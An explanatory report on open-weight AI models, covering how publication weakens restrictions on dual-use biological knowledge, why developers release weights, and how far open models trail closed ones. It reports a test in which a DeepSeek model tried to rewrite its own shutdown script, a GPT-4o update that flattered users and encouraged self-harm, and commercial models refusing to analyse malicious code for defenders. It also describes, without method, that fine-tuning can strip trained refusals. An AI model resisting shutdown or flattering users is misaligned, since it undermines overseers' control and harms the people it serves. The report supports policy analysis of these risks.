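# Open AI models and the difficulty of restricting dangerous biological knowledge

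## What open AI models are, and the argument about dangerous biology

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Many proposals for keeping AI from helping with biological weapons assume instead that a company keeps the model on its own servers, makes it refuse certain requests, monitors how customers use it, and can switch it off. Developers now publish open models that are not far behind the best company-run ones, and some researchers argue that restrictions designed for company-run models either stop working once a model is published or only delay misuse. The problem is harder in biology than in other fields because medicine depends on much of the same knowledge.

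### Weights, and who holds them

Today's language models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. To train the model, the developer feeds it a vast quantity of text, and an algorithm measures how far each output is from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Everything the finished model can do, from translating a letter to explaining an experiment, depends on its weights. Developers don't write these abilities as rules, so they can't remove one by deleting a line of code. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge a model has absorbed in training is hard to remove or substantially change.

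Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues arrange the ways a developer can release a model along a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next step, people can use it only through an app. After that, outside software can query it through a programming interface, and then customers can also adapt it through that interface. In all these cases the model is closed, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. Some developers also release the training data and code, with or without conditions on use.

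A company that runs a model on its own computers can read requests, filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can also withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published the same year and that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If a similar fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines.

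Many people call every downloadable model "open source", a term Hall describes as "imprecise but evocative shorthand" in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, sets a stricter standard in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models do not meet this standard. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came with restrictive licences and without training code.

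Weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, so people can misuse one for biology even if it is not open source in the strict sense. But outsiders who want to check what a developer left out of the training data need information that open-weight releases tend to lack. According to Casper and colleagues, developers' documentation often omits even how much material they filtered.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model on additional data, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original training cost. A hospital can use it to adapt a downloaded model to medical note-taking, and someone else can use it to undo the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

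### Knowledge with two uses

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge that serves medicine and research but could also help someone cause harm. A vaccine team needs to understand how a virus infects people, how the immune system recognises it and how it changes over time, and a person who wanted to make a disease worse would want to understand the same things. Advice on why an experiment failed also helps whoever is running it. People who design tests of AI models rely on this overlap. They often cannot lawfully or ethically ask volunteers to attempt the dangerous procedure, so they measure how much a model helps with a harmless one that resembles it.

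Even when a company can see a user's request, it is hard to judge the user's intent. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that Anthropic described these people as working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm. Researchers may not see the problem in their own work either. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists limited awareness among scientists as one of the main obstacles.

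General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. They can explain and advise, for example by summarising a field, comparing methods or suggesting why a result looks wrong. Biological models learn from data such as protein structures or DNA sequences, and they predict and design. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, learned from a public archive of known structures. Other biological models propose proteins that do not exist in nature.

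Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of these models by whom they help and how. Language models make existing knowledge available to more people, while biological design tools increase what already skilled people can achieve. Where both are available, more people can reach that higher level of capability. Sandbrink called these risks largely speculative at the time and left open how far a chatbot can replace tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up through lab work. A model can describe an undocumented technique but may do little to provide the manual skill needed to carry it out.

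The boundary has since blurred, because language models can now operate biological software for users who could not have operated it alone. A design is still only a prediction until someone makes and tests it, and many designs do not work. Developers of the major language models train them to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a survey that Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological models, so most of those models have no safeguards to remove.

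### The argument

The case that publication defeats restrictions on biological knowledge has four steps:

1. Capable models will reach the public. Some developer will publish one, or others will reproduce what a closed model can do.
2. Once a model is public, nobody can recall it or supervise its use.
3. Most restrictions on biological knowledge in models rely on recall or supervision, and people who hold the weights can undo most of the others cheaply.
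4. Those restrictions therefore fail, or only delay the moment when dangerous help becomes freely available.

Versions of this argument appear across the policy literature. *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026), an explainer for policy readers, says closed models are safer because the company can monitor them and add guardrails that users cannot remove by retraining. Downloaded models generally lack these protections. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall a released model and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards. A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, puts the point more strongly. It criticises Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for treating the company's training methods as a key defence against misuse, and argues that such training offers "little to no defense" once models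 are open.

"Some developer" in step 1 means that one developer anywhere in the world is enough. A company can keep its own weights secret and filter its own data carefully, and the argument still holds if a competitor does neither. "Most" in step 3 allows for exceptions, and filtering is the obvious candidate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls it the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. The "or" in step 4 covers a wide range of outcomes, and a delay of three months would justify very different policies from a delay of five years.

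People who accept all four steps still disagree about what to do. *The Open-Weight Problem* calls for serious discussion of when developers should publish weights at all, and for more research on safeguards that act during training. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if capable models are freely available anyway, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop a malicious user elsewhere and leaves the strongest systems with a few companies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want work on both safeguards and society's capacity to withstand misuse, because they consider prevention alone unreliable once weights are public.

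The restrictions in dispute are these:

- Refusals and monitoring: the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and watches how people use it.
- Filtered training data: the developer removes dangerous biology before training, so that the model never learns it.
- Restricted papers and data: journals, funders and databases limit who can read the most dangerous findings.
- Legal limits on publication: a government forbids the release of some weights or attaches conditions to it.

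The argument affects some of these measures more than others. Monitoring requires a developer who runs the model, so step 2 directly undermines it. Restrictions on papers and data take effect earlier and could affect every developer at once, at least for findings that are not already public. Laws on publication are meant to make step 1 false.

### What evidence would count

The arrival of capable public models can be partly measured by the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put this lag at three to twelve months, depending on the ability. A short and steady lag would support step 1, especially if it also held on tests of biological knowledge. Step 1 would be weaker if the lag widened, or if there were signs that open models perform worse in real work than their scores on standard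 tests suggest. It would be false for the models that matter most here if developers who found dangerous biological ability in their own models held them back and nobody else released comparable ones, however quickly open models caught up at writing code. For reproduction, the relevant studies examine distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and how much of the stronger model's ability carries over.

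A developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it, but how much this matters in practice is less clear. A hosting site can take a model down, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues regard as a significant barrier for casual users, though not for a determined person who can find another copy. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which some users rent from cloud companies instead of running the models at home. *The Open-Weight Problem* acknowledges that some cloud-hosted models may be an exception to the rule that nobody monitors how open models are used. The useful evidence on step 2 would therefore be records of where people run these models, how many copies survive a takedown, and whether investigators can trace a harmful version to its source. If nearly all use of the most capable open models passed through a handful of cloud companies, a fair amount of supervision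 would remain after publication.

The word to test in step 3 is "cheaply". Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the most a developer can hope for is to make the job onerous. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how much effort someone who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard. To measure it, a test team tries to restore the missing ability in a protected model and records how much data, computing power and expertise the attempt took. If a hobbyist could do it in an afternoon, step 3 would be true for that safeguard. If the attempt took nearly as many resources as training a new model, step 3 would be false for it, although somebody else's unprotected model might still be available to download. A method that holds up on a small model may also fail on a large one.

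Evidence for the conclusion has to cover both how long the delay lasts and how people use it. A six-month delay is worth little unless something else changes in that time, such as governments and companies improving disease surveillance or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Step 4 also does not establish danger by itself. Someone could grant that every restriction fails and still think the harm small, because libraries already hold the information or because laboratory work is the real obstacle. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving comparable groups the same task, one with a model and one with only the internet. Analysts use the results to try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what search engines, textbooks and existing models already allow. The baseline has to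 be chosen carefully. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, since each new model may look acceptable compared with the one before it.

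## Why developers publish their models, and when they hold back

Step 1 of the argument, that capable models will reach the public, depends on companies continuing to give away models that cost them a great deal to make. Most of their reasons for doing so are commercial or political. A developer that publishes to win customers could also stop for reasons unrelated to safety, and some developers have recently begun to hold some things back.

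### What developers gain

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for Kimi K3, the large language model it unveiled in mid-July 2026. Within three days it had stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the model's weights allowed companies with spare computing capacity to serve the people Moonshot had to turn away. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that publishing lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" in which others have invested. This is attractive to Chinese laboratories because American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022, though Chan does not think the shortage fully explains the Chinese preference for open weights. Moonshot still earns money by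 selling subscriptions and access to its own hosted copy.

Cheap open models put pressure on rivals' prices. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Many customers would accept that trade-off for routine work. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, offered less of a saving. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put its launch price at roughly $12 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill usage), close to what Anthropic charged for its mid-range models. The weights also came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Nobody yet knows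 whether giving models away is profitable in the long run. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight developers, found the long-term viability of their commercial strategies uncertain.

Publishing models has helped developers win users. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, seven of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. This shows that programmers who can choose freely among models often choose these. It doesn't show that most of the world's AI use has moved to Chinese models, because the figure measures text, not people, and excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. OpenRouter's customers also reach the models through hosting companies, which could in principle monitor the traffic,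 so an open model can be popular without most people running it unsupervised.

Governments want their countries' models to spread too. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". The Beijing Municipal Government promoted Kimi K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Meinhardt and Nong found that state support had played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open models, but saw no guarantee that it would continue. Competition with China now gives American companies a reason to publish. Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative to the Chinese models, and Chan thinks the leading American laboratories risk losing ground if Chinese models are the easiest for companies around the world to adopt.

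Some customers cannot or do not want to send their data to another company. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. Mistral, a Paris company, has long sold European firms and governments models to run on their own machines. The Next Web reported that it released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention to Chinese open weights in early 2025, publishes mainly under the permissive MIT licence. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that foreign companies can therefore use its models without sending sensitive data to servers elsewhere. But James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that buyers may not know what is in an open-weight model, or whether it might "phone home" with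 their data.

With biological models, scientific custom matters more than sales. Biologists expect the author of a published result to share enough for others to check it and build on it. A laboratory that withholds its model therefore has to answer to journals, reviewers and colleagues, on top of the risk of losing customers that language-model companies also face. Google DeepMind followed the custom in July 2021, when it released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, its protein-structure model. In May 2024, however, *Nature* published the paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, and hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. That November the company released the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers on request.

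### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights also argue that publication makes AI safer and fairer, partly because outsiders can inspect a published model without asking permission. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some closed-model companies give special access to researchers who study defensive security, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. They don't need special access to study an open model.

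A test published in late November 2026 shows what outsiders can find. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, examined a DeepSeek model with and without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them. Someone testing only the hosted service would have seen the lower figure. DeepSeek commissioned the test, and a closed developer could commission a similar one, so the example does not prove that scrutiny requires open weights. But a closed developer can choose who examines its model and what they may look at, while a developer of open models loses that control once it releases the weights.

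Another argument for openness is that if only a few companies control the strongest models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Ion Stoica objects to this concentration of control, and also doubts that American restrictions would stop capable models from spreading. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, instead fears a world dominated by open-weight models, which he called "a dystopian hellscape" in a post quoted by Scientific American.

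Stoica's reasoning is hard to fault when an equally capable model is already available elsewhere. It applies less well to a model that nobody else can match, because a company that keeps such a model to itself delays the spread of its abilities, at least until someone catches up. If every developer reasons this way, each can tell itself that its own restraint would change nothing because another company will publish. The strongest model then gets published even if all of them would have preferred that no one publish it.

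Supporters also argue that open models help defenders, and they gained a good example in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, was investigating an attack on its own systems. It first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so it used a Chinese open-weight model for the investigation, Hall reports.

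Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. DeepSeek adds that a defence people can adapt and run themselves makes society less dependent on any single provider.

All this supports giving defenders a model that will help them, and publication is one way to do that. Another is to verify who the defenders are and give them a version with fewer refusals, as some closed developers already do for security researchers. But developers have to set this up before an emergency and identify the right people. In biology, a vaccine researcher whom a hosted model refuses has the same complaint as Hugging Face, and an open model may solve the problem in the same way. But a company can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it, while a medical defence has to go through development, trials and manufacture.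 Giving attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time is therefore harder to justify in biology than in software.

### DeepSeek's conditions for open release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy. In it, DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but gave conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights. ChinaTechNews cites a description of the policy as China's first on frontier AI risk written specifically for open-weight release.

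DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. For biology, evaluators look at whether a model makes it easier to build or use a weapon. In each area, they examine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its open-weight releases separately, so a model approved for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for download.

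Hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate decisions because a hosted model runs behind filters on DeepSeek's servers, and people who download the weights do not get those filters. DeepSeek therefore commits to switching off its service-level guardrails when it tests any model it intends to publish. This comes much closer to what a downloader would have, but the test still includes refusals trained into the weights, which a downloader can undo by fine-tuning.

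DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that people can download and with the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. It assigns a separate tier for each risk area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) stresses that an overall benchmark ranking does not determine the tier, so a model with middling general scores could still be placed in the top tier for biology.

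| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to its red lines, applies strict safeguards, completes the test without guardrails, considers release in stages and obtains the ethics committee's approval |
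| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | DeepSeek does not publish unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which it must document internally |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it has decided not to cross, from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published jointly. At L2 it also prefers safeguards that keep working after release, according to Cheng's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the fullest published account of the document. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports.

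The boundaries between the tiers move as other developers' models improve. Suppose DeepSeek has a model slightly better at biology than anything people can download. That puts it in L2, so the company must do the extra analysis and get the committee's approval. If a competitor publishes a stronger model the following week, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. The line between L2 and L3 also shifts when closed developers advance, so a model too capable to publish in December could fall into L2 by summer.

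This follows the logic of marginal risk and is sensible up to a point, because withholding a model protects nobody if a better one is already freely available. But small increases in risk can add up, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues described. DeepSeek seems to have anticipated this, since Cheng reports that the company's risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a danger as well as its marginal one. Its red lines are also meant to stay the same whatever competitors do. How well they work will depend on the people who apply them, because the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its safety-margin analyses.

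Nearly all the members of DeepSeek's ethics committee work for the company. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases, and to publish with each new model a statement of the risks it assessed and its reasons for releasing the model. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether such voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

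Within a day, on 4 December, the Shanghai news site Guancha found that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Its article, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), relied on copies that social media users had saved and gave no explanation from the company. The ChinaTechNews article, published later, treated the policy as current and did not mention the removal. As of 5 December, it was unclear whether DeepSeek had withdrawn the policy, was revising it or had posted it too early, so the document is good evidence of what the company considered but a less reliable guide to what it will do.

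### Other developers that hold something back

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn of 2026, Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training text and from the simulated tasks on which it practised, while keeping general programming. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the reductions.

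So the removal had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored 33% on the test, so even after the cuts Moonshot gave the public a far more capable hacking tool than its last one. This is consistent with its stated aim, because "absolute frontier" refers to the best models of any kind, including closed ones. Moonshot can therefore raise the level of what people can download as long as it stays below that frontier.

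Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have also announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. Like Moonshot's, these measures concern hacking. DeepSeek's policy is the only one of the four that covers dangerous biological knowledge, although a company that has learned to hold back one ability may find it easier to hold back another.

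Alibaba did not publish the weights of its best model, Qwen4-Max, which it launched in mid-November 2026 as a rival to the leading American systems, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It still publishes smaller models in the same family, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose release TechNode listed on 4 December. OpenAI and Google similarly offer open-weight models for anyone to download but keep their most capable models on controlled services. Companies may withhold models for reasons other than safety. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can serve many customers from its own data centres, so it needs other companies' computers less than Moonshot does. If Chan is right about why scarce computing power favours publication, a developer that acquires more computing power or a stronger brand has less reason to publish its best models.

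### Whether one publisher is enough

Step 1 needs only one developer willing to publish. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that produce highly capable systems and publish the weights. Amazon, Mistral and others outside China do the same. Even if each developer is cautious, at least one may well publish a dangerous model. Suppose seven developers could publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all seven hold back is 0.9^7, or about 48%. With three developers, it is about 73%.

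Both assumptions in that sum are open to challenge. The decisions are not independent, because companies in one country face the same government, recruit from the same pool of researchers and watch what their competitors do. DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework that others can use too, and within a few months Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent had all taken steps against the same kind of ability. Several companies could hold back together because of a shared rule or widespread alarm, or publish together under commercial pressure. The number of relevant developers also depends on the ability in question. Seven companies may publish strong models while only one or two could produce a model that gives expert help with a difficult biological problem. Until others reach that level, whether such a model is published depends on those one or two companies.

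A developer can also publish a model but withhold one of its abilities, as Moonshot did. The developer gives up far less this way than by not releasing the model, so companies that would never agree to stop publishing might agree to this. It would be harder for them to accept for biology than for hacking, because they hope to win hospitals and drug companies as customers.

If the leading publishers all held back their best models, earlier releases would stay available, and the most capable open model would be whatever the next developer was willing to publish. The length of the delay would then depend on how quickly that developer improved. If every company adopted DeepSeek's tiers instead, the restriction would be weaker. Each company could still publish models that were better than the best open model but short of the frontier, as long as they stayed within its red lines, so the open level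 would keep rising behind the closed one. Only the red lines would set a limit that does not move as competitors improve, and each company would judge for itself where its models stood.

Restraint by a few large companies would limit access to biological models less than access to language models. Biological models usually cost far less to train than a leading language model, so university groups can build them, and the scientific custom behind the protest over AlphaFold 3 encourages those groups to publish. In November 2024, six months after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of comparable accuracy that anyone could download and use, including commercially.

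## How soon open models match closed ones

Boltz-1 took six months to match AlphaFold 3. Researchers have measured this interval, called the capability lag, many times for language models, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between two and seven months. A lag this short supports step 1 of the argument, at least for general ability. The lag in biology is less certain because nobody has published an equally good measurement of it.

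### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the days between the first closed model reaching a certain score on a test and the first open-weight model reaching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September 2026, and Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights 64 days later, on 4 November.

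By 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The public had waited 64 days for a downloadable equivalent of Fable 5.1, while the 93-day figure is the age of the best ability that anyone could download. That age grows daily until the next strong release, so a lag quoted on release day will look shorter than an average over the whole year.

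The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Raschka also calculated the lags of older models at launch, which were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures show no steady trend.

Every score has a margin of error, so researchers also have to decide what counts as matching. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open model came out ahead in at least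 5% of the recalculations, they counted it as having plausibly caught up. By this test, open models were four months behind on average. The lag was six months when the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The best closed model led by an average of 8 index points over those months, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Four months is therefore closer to the earliest an open model might have caught up than to when it probably did. Someone worried about misuse may still want to plan for the earlier date.

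The choice of test matters about as much. Several groups measured GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open models over time, used Artificial Analysis's main index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used tests in software, science, mathematics and hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested only hacking skills.

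| Measured by | Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
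| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 more favourably, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it no more than about two months behind Anthropic. CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 a private software test it had written, and the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can train on problems similar to those in a public test, which they can't easily do for a private one. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, so its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

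An average can also hide opposite trends. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin was sceptical and repeated the exercise on 18 of the firm's measures. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other measures it had grown moderately. Raschka's calculation still showed a gap of three months on 3 December.

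Another approach compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, an organisation that rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also found that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these figures imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can at any given time (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

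### Hacking is well measured, and biology is not

Among the abilities that worry governments, hacking has the most careful lag estimates. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert, and on simulated company networks where a model must carry out a long attack on its own. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag was longer on the simulated networks, but the institute treats those results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

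Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's index that uses only hacking tests. In the scores reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

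The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. UK AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models of April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it cautioned that its figure did not predict how soon open models would repeat them. Such jumps lengthen the lag until open developers catch up. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, but in late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and Epoch's index still had GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. Even so, the limited release had kept the ability from the public for only about five months.

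A model can be close to the frontier in general but much further behind in one field, so its general ranking can overstate its ability in that field. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July, had upset estimates that put China six to 12 months behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

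The same mistake is possible with biology, in either direction. No published estimate for biology is as good as those for general ability or hacking, and UK AISI says explicitly that readers cannot draw inferences from its results about other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 biological questions, but it scored how fully the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. The results therefore don't show when an open model reached a given level of biological skill.

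General science tests include biology, but they mix it with physics and chemistry, and some have become too easy to be useful for comparing the leading models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, CAISI recorded 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5, each with a margin of error of about two points. Nearly every strong model scores above 90% on this test, so it is a poor measure of how far apart they are on harder work.

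In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test of biology itself, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts even in those experts' own areas. This result compares models with people, so it doesn't show how far open models lag behind closed ones. To estimate that lag, someone would have to give open and closed models the same biology tests as each model comes out, and publish the dates when they reached the same scores.

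Until someone measures the lag for biology directly, any estimate of it comes from other fields. Dborin's results suggest some caution in using an index that leans heavily on coding, where open developers have caught up fastest. UK AISI's results suggest that an open model might match a closed one at answering biology questions before it can match it at planning and troubleshooting a long project.

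### How ability spreads without the original developer's consent

A closed model's abilities can reach the public through cheaper training, distillation, theft or independent reproduction, and often through several of these at once.

Training gets cheaper as researchers find better methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computing. This gradually brings a given ability within reach of smaller companies, and eventually of universities.

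More efficient training cannot by itself explain a lag of only four months, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored within two index points of GPT-5 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-eleventh as many. Efficiency gains of sixfold a year would have cut the operations needed by only a little more than half over that period. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio may be smaller, but other things probably helped Moonshot as well.

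Open models may be catching up with closed ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer can collect those answers through one or more ordinary accounts, without access to the stronger model's weights. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

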